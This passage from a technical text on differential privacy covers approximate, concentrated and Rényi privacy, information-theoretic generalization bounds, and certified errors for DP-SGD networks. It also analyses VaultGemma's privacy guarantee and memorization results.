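where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, remark that most practical learning algorithms fail to satisfy pure differential privacy, which makes the classical results inapplicable to them.

### How δ grows along the chain

The most common weaker guarantee is approximate differential privacy. An algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if

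P_s(A) ≤ e^ε × P_t(A) + δ

for every event A and all neighbouring datasets s and t. Setting δ = 0 gives pure privacy. With a positive δ, an output may be possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour, provided that all such outputs together have probability at most δ.

Now repeat the chain argument for two datasets that differ in k records. The first two steps give

P_0(A) ≤ e^ε × [e^ε × P_2(A) + δ] + δ = e^(2ε) × P_2(A) + δ(1 + e^ε).

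Each further step multiplies the accumulated allowance by e^ε and adds another δ. After k steps the allowances form a geometric series, and

P_s(A) ≤ e^(kε) × P_t(A) + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^(−6), the last term is 0.000016 for 10 changed records and 0.21 for 100. From 116 records on, it exceeds 1, and the inequality holds trivially because no probability is above 1. According to Bun and Steinke, the inequality generally stops being useful at a group size of order ln(1/δ)/ε. A training set usually has far more records than that, so the inequality no longer limits how much the output probabilities can differ between the real training set and a made-up one.

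### Publishing a few records

A simple algorithm shows how much information can leak under (ε, δ)-DP. It publishes each training record, with its position, independently with probability δ. Replacing record i affects the output only if the algorithm publishes record i, so no event's probability changes by more than δ. The algorithm is therefore (0, δ)-DP, which implies (ε, δ)-DP for every ε.

Suppose the training set consists of 1,000 independent fair bits, the reference dataset is 1,000 zeros, and δ = 10^(−6). If the real training set contains a single 1, the algorithm may publish it. This output has probability zero under the reference distribution Q, so the KL divergence from Q is infinite. The mutual information is still tiny, because the algorithm has only a one-in-a-million chance of publishing each bit.

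For independent records that each have entropy H, the mutual information is

I(W;S) = nδH.

With fair bits this is 0.0007 nats, but ε, δ and n do not limit H. If each record is a one-megabyte file of random bits, H is about 5.5 million nats and the output carries 5,500 nats on average, even though the algorithm publishes nothing in 99.9 per cent of runs. Maximal leakage has no limit either, because for records with M possible values it equals n ln[1 + δ(M − 1)], which grows without bound as M increases.

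The chance that the algorithm publishes at least one person's record is at most nδ. If δ = 1/n, this happens in about 63 per cent of runs, so a sensible δ is well below 1/n.

When records depend on each other, an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm can reveal a secret every time. For example, suppose n people all hold the same symbol, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^(−6). If more than half of the records share a symbol, the algorithm releases it with a probability that depends on the number of copies. Otherwise, it answers "no majority", and it gives the same answer when it withholds a majority symbol. The probability of release is δ for the smallest possible majority. Each further copy multiplies it by e^ε and adds δ until it is close to one half. From there, the probability of withholding the symbol follows the same steps in reverse, reaching zero 218 copies above half.

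With 436 identical records, this algorithm always outputs the correct symbol, whether there are a thousand possible symbols or 10^100. With 10^100 symbols, the output carries 230 nats of information, more than five times nε. By the packing argument, a purely private algorithm with the same ε would need at least 2,296 records to be right half the time.

### Gaussian noise keeps the divergence finite

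(ε, δ)-DP does not distinguish Gaussian noise, which never publishes a record outright, from a mechanism that does so with probability δ. Under Gaussian noise, large log-likelihood ratios are so rare that the average log-likelihood ratio, which is the KL divergence, is finite. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres a distance Δ apart, it equals Δ²/(2σ²).

The comparison with a made-up dataset therefore still works. Suppose an algorithm releases the number of yes answers among 1,000 people with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10. Changing one answer gives a divergence of 1/200 = 0.005 nats, almost the same as for Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. Changing all 1,000 answers gives 1,000²/200 = 5,000 nats, compared with 99 for the Laplace noise. With Gaussian noise, the divergence grows with the square of the number of changes because the log-likelihood ratio isn't capped as it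 would be under pure privacy.

Bun and Steinke turned this behaviour into a definition. It uses the Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1:

D_α(P ‖ Q) = [1/(α − 1)] × ln (average of [P(W)/Q(W)]^(α−1)), with W drawn from P.

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the largest log-likelihood ratio, so higher orders give more weight to the most revealing outputs. An algorithm satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy with parameter ρ, or ρ-zCDP, if

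D_α(P_s ‖ P_t) ≤ ρα

for all neighbouring datasets and every α above 1. Gaussian noise satisfies it with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the most that one record can shift the centre, and the inequality is then exact at every order. The noisy count above has ρ = 0.005.

The guarantee lies between pure and approximate privacy. Every ρ-zCDP algorithm is also (ε, δ)-DP for every positive δ, with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

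For the noisy count, δ = 10^(−6) gives ε = 0.53. A smaller δ requires a larger ε, but any positive δ is achievable. The record-publishing algorithm has no such trade-off, because it may reveal a record with probability δ however large ε is.

### Information bounds for concentrated privacy

To bound the information about a whole training set, we need a version of group privacy. KL divergences alone do not add up along a chain, as the Laplace example showed earlier. Bun and Steinke get around this with an inequality that connects different orders of the Rényi divergence. For any three distributions P, R and Q and any k above 1,

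D_α(P ‖ Q) ≤ [kα/(kα − 1)] × D_β(P ‖ R) + D_(kα)(R ‖ Q), where β = (kα − 1)/(k − 1).

Let R be the output distribution after k − 1 changes and Q the one after k. If the bound for k − 1 changes is (k − 1)²ρβ, the first term is at most k(k − 1)ρα. The last change contributes at most ρkα, because its divergence has order kα, so the total is at most k²ρα. The orders required increase with the length of the chain, so the definition has to cover all of them.

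Setting k = n and letting α approach 1 gives KL(P_s ‖ Q) ≤ ρn² for any fixed reference dataset. By the golden formula,

I(W;S) ≤ ρn²

for every population. For independent records the limit is ρn, the result behind the earlier nε²/2 bound for pure privacy.

For 1,000 records and ρ = 0.005, the two bounds are 5,000 and 5 nats. The noisy count of independent fair bits carries about 0.6 nats.

The information can actually grow with the square of n. Suppose 1,000 people give identical answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with each common answer decided by a fair coin flip. An algorithm releases the share of yes answers to every question, adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.32 to each share. One person can change each of the 1,000 shares by 0.001, so ρ is again 0.005. Rounding each share to 0 or 1 recovers 94 per cent of the common answers, and the output carries at least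 470 nats. A purely private algorithm with ε = 0.1, which also satisfies 0.005-zCDP, could release at most 100 nats.

With more information about the common answers, a learner needs fewer records. Bun and Steinke compare how many records are necessary and sufficient for two tasks at a fixed accuracy. The table omits constant factors and, in its last entry, logarithmic factors too.

| Guarantee | Frequencies of T symbols | Averages of d yes-or-no answers |
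|---|---|---|
| ε-DP | ln(T)/ε | d/ε |
| ρ-zCDP | √(ln(T)/ρ) | √(d/ρ) |
| (ε, δ)-DP | ln(1/δ)/ε | √(d ln(1/δ))/ε |

Only (ε, δ)-DP makes the number of records needed independent of T, through algorithms like the one that named the shared symbol. Bun and Steinke also prove that, for tasks that consist of estimating averages, concentrated privacy can reduce the number of records needed to roughly its square root at best. If a ρ-zCDP algorithm succeeds with n records, some purely private algorithm succeeds with on the order of n² records, when the privacy parameters and the accuracy are constants.

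### What (ε, δ)-DP says about overfitting

(ε, δ)-DP does not bound mutual information, so a generalization bound has to exclude the rare runs in which the algorithm leaks a record. Approximate max-information does this by allowing the limit to fail with a small probability β.

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, approach the problem through inequalities that carry the probability of an event from one distribution to another. For any distributions P and Q, any event E and any number γ of at least 1,

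P(E) ≤ γ × Q(E) + E_γ(P ‖ Q).

The last term is the hockey-stick divergence, the largest value of P(A) − γQ(A) over all events A. To study overfitting, let P be the joint distribution of the training set and the output, let Q be the distribution in which the two are independent, and let E be the event that the generalization gap is at least η. Large gaps are rare under Q because the output does not depend on the training set.

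The hockey-stick divergence is at most β exactly when the β-approximate max-information is at most ln γ. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* had already bounded that quantity for (ε, δ)-DP algorithms on independent records. Combining the two results gives, for ε up to 1/2 and δ below ε,

P(|gap| ≥ η) ≤ 2 exp[c₂(nε² + n√(δ/ε)) − nη²/(2σ²)] + e^(−nε²) + c₁n√(δ/ε).

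Here σ describes how widely the loss can vary, as in Xu and Raginsky's theorem. The constants c₁ and c₂ are unspecified, so we cannot use the inequality to certify any particular model. The δ also needs to be very small. Even with c₁ = 1, reducing the last term to 1 per cent for 10,000 records at ε = 0.1 requires a δ of 10^(−13).

Lampert and colleagues prove a bound with explicit constants and a much milder condition. For an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm, n independent records from one population and any β of at least nδ, write β₀ = β − nδ. The β-approximate max-information is then at most the smaller of nε and

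nε²/8 + ε√(n ln(1/β₀)/2) + (nδ/β₀) × c,

where c = e^(2ε) + ε − 1 + e^√(32 ln(1/β₀)/n). The second expression requires β₀ to be positive.

In the proof of the nε part, we reveal the records one at a time and compare the output's probability before and after each one. Wherever the probability grows by more than a factor of e^ε, we remove the excess. Under (ε, δ)-DP, each step removes at most δ, so all n steps remove at most nδ. The pure bound still holds on what remains, where the log-likelihood ratio is at most nε. The argument fails for dependent records, because revealing one also changes the probabilities of those still to come, and the algorithm that always names a shared symbol would violate the bound.

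At δ = 0 the result improves on the earlier one for pure privacy, whose first term was nε²/2. For the classifier with a training error of 5 per cent on 10,000 records, the certified error at 95 per cent confidence falls from 8.0 to 6.9 per cent at ε = 0.1, and from 51 to 25 per cent at ε = 1. Lampert and colleagues note that only the constant can improve, since nε² is known to be the right order.

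A positive δ has little effect until nδ comes close to β. The table gives the limit for 10,000 records, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.025.

| δ | nδ | Limit on approximate max-information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 26.1 |
| 10^(−7) | 0.001 | 26.2 |
| 10^(−6) | 0.01 | 28.0 |
| 2 × 10^(−6) | 0.02 | 34.6 |
| 2.5 × 10^(−6) | 0.025 | 1,000 |
| above 2.5 × 10^(−6) | above 0.025 | none |

The last row is a proven impossibility. Lampert and colleagues use an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record, with its position, with probability nδ, and otherwise outputs nothing. Let each record be one of M equally likely values. The published record matches the training set with probability nδ. Against an independent training set, it would match with probability only nδ/M. For any β below nδ, the max-information is therefore at least

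ln M + ln[1 − β/(nδ)],

which grows without limit as M increases. No formula in n, ε, δ and β can bound it.

### Rényi privacy and the structure of the noise

Implementations of DP-SGD usually track Rényi divergences during training and convert them to an (ε, δ) guarantee at the end. The underlying guarantee is Rényi differential privacy (RDP). For a fixed order α, an algorithm satisfies (α, ε)-RDP if D_α(P_s ‖ P_t) ≤ ε for all neighbouring datasets s and t. Concentrated privacy requires this bound at every order, with ε = ρα.

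A Rényi differential privacy guarantee at a single order above 1 is enough to bound mutual information when the records are independent. KL divergence is never larger than Rényi divergence of such an order, so the output distributions on neighbouring datasets have a KL divergence of at most ε, and the proof by Bun and Steinke gives I(W;S) ≤ nε for n records.

For approximate max-information, Lampert and colleagues prove two bounds under (α, ε)-RDP, again for independent records. One is

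n × [ε + ln(1/β)/(α − 1)],

the counterpart of nε. The other is

v + 2√(v ln(2/β)) + ln(2/β)/(α − 1), where v = (n/8) × [ε + ln(8/β)/(α − 1)]².

It is smaller when privacy is strong. Neither needs β to exceed a threshold, because a single RDP guarantee implies an (ε′, δ)-DP guarantee for every positive δ, with a larger ε′ for a smaller δ.

Knowing that the noise is Gaussian tightens the bound further. With 10,000 records, β = 0.025, and noise with a standard deviation 100 times the largest effect of one record, the Rényi bound is about 6.5 nats, and a bound that Lampert and colleagues derive directly from the Gaussian density is 4.1 nats. With a standard deviation only 10 times that effect, the two bounds are about 200 and 195 nats.

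One analysis of "streaming" DP-SGD, which uses every record in exactly one batch, gives a bound with leading term n/σ², where σ is the noise multiplier. Splitting the same records into more, smaller batches lowers the bound, but every batch adds fresh noise, so the model gets worse.

### Certified errors for neural networks

Lampert and colleagues use these results to apply Dziugaite and Roy's idea of a privately learned prior with DP-SGD, an algorithm used in practice. They train a network with DP-SGD on the full training set and use a normal distribution centred on its weights as the prior. A second stage, which need not be private, adjusts a normal distribution over networks to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The bound includes terms for the divergence between the two distributions and the max-information of the first stage. All the resulting bounds hold with 95 per cent confidence and account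 for the choice among up to 100 combinations of training settings and 10 widths of the prior.

For the MNIST digits, which include 60,000 training images, the network has three hidden layers of 600 units each and about 1.2 million weights. The table compares a prior chosen without data, one from streaming DP-SGD, and one from DP-SGD with random batches, which may pass over the data several times.

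| Prior | Max-information (nats) | Certified error of the private model | Training error after second stage | Certified error after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without data | – | – | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| Streaming DP-SGD | 1,381 | 33.7% | 16.3% | 27.3% |
| DP-SGD, random batches | 1,224 | 24.8% | 14.4% | 23.3% |

The private priors raise the training error but give a better certificate, because the final distribution stays much closer to them. Dziugaite and Roy's best figure for the same data was 21 per cent, but it depended on an untested assumption about their sampler that the 23.3 per cent figure does not require.

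CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of objects in ten classes, so random guessing gives an error of 90 per cent. Here the private prior comes from DP-SGD with random batches.

| Weights in the network | Max-information (nats) | Certified error of the private model | Training error after second stage | Certified error after second stage | Certified error, prior without data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
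| 9,946 | 757 | 78.0% | 53.4% | 71.6% | 73.8% |
| 5,851,338 | 342 | 79.7% | 62.9% | 78.2% | none |
| 13,193,930 | 757 | 84.8% | 64.8% | 75.7% | none |

For the two large networks, a prior chosen without data gives no certificate, so any certified error below 90 per cent is progress. These errors are still too high for practical use. Most of each certified error is training error, which is high because of the noise. The max-information of the largest network is only 0.015 nats per image.

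More data at a fixed level of privacy does not improve the leading term, as with the earlier limits on the average gap. Lampert and colleagues conclude that, at least by this analysis, the way to guarantee generalization is to strengthen privacy. More data helps indirectly, because a learner with more records can tolerate more noise.

### VaultGemma

In 2025, Google released the weights of a billion-parameter language model that it had trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The model has a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10) (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Two datasets are neighbours if they are identical except that one sequence is blanked out in one of them.

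The guarantee covers single sequences, not whole documents or people. The training pipeline splits long documents across several sequences and may sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. Group privacy extends the guarantee to several sequences at once, but the protection weakens as their number grows. If a text fills one sequence and appears seven times, blanking all seven copies can change an output probability by up to a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, plus an allowance of 0.00002. For 13 or more sequences, the allowance exceeds 1 and the stated guarantee gives no protection.

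The pure nε bound does not apply because δ is positive, and it would be too large to be of much use anyway. Google does not give the number of sequences, but the dataset's 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion, so nε would be 25 billion nats. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the whole model file can hold only about 11 billion nats.

The bound on approximate max-information would not apply either, even if the sequences were independent, because it requires nδ to be below β, and therefore below 1, and here nδ is about 1.4. Converting the guarantee to replacements increases nδ further, since a replacement takes two steps and raises δ to 9.2 × 10^(−10). The published ε and δ alone do not imply any finite limit.

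VaultGemma's published training settings allow a better calculation. Training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of σ = 0.614. With 12.7 billion sequences, each one has a probability of q = 0.000041 of entering a given batch. Blanking a sequence then changes the distribution of one noisy update by a KL divergence of at most q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), which adds up to at most 0.0022 nats over all the steps. If the sequences were independent, Feldman and Steinke's inequality would limit the information in the weights to 0.0022 nats per sequence, or 28 million nats in total. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average generalization gap would be at most 3.3 percentage points.

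But the sequences are not independent, because many come from the same document. We can still bound the information without independence by comparing the real run with a run on blank sequences, since Gaussian noise keeps the divergence between them finite. However, a full batch can shift each update by half a million times the clipping threshold, which makes the bound about 3.6 × 10^16 nats. This exceeds the 1.6 × 10^14 nats that the training text could contain even if every token were chosen at random from the vocabulary.

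Sinha and colleagues also tested memorization directly. They took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the sample. None of the continuations matched, even allowing for differences in a tenth of the text, whereas all the earlier Gemma models trained without privacy had reproduced some of their training text. The noise made the model much weaker. It answered 11 per cent of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, against 40 per cent for a non-private Gemma model of the same size, and performed about as well overall as models from about five years earlier.
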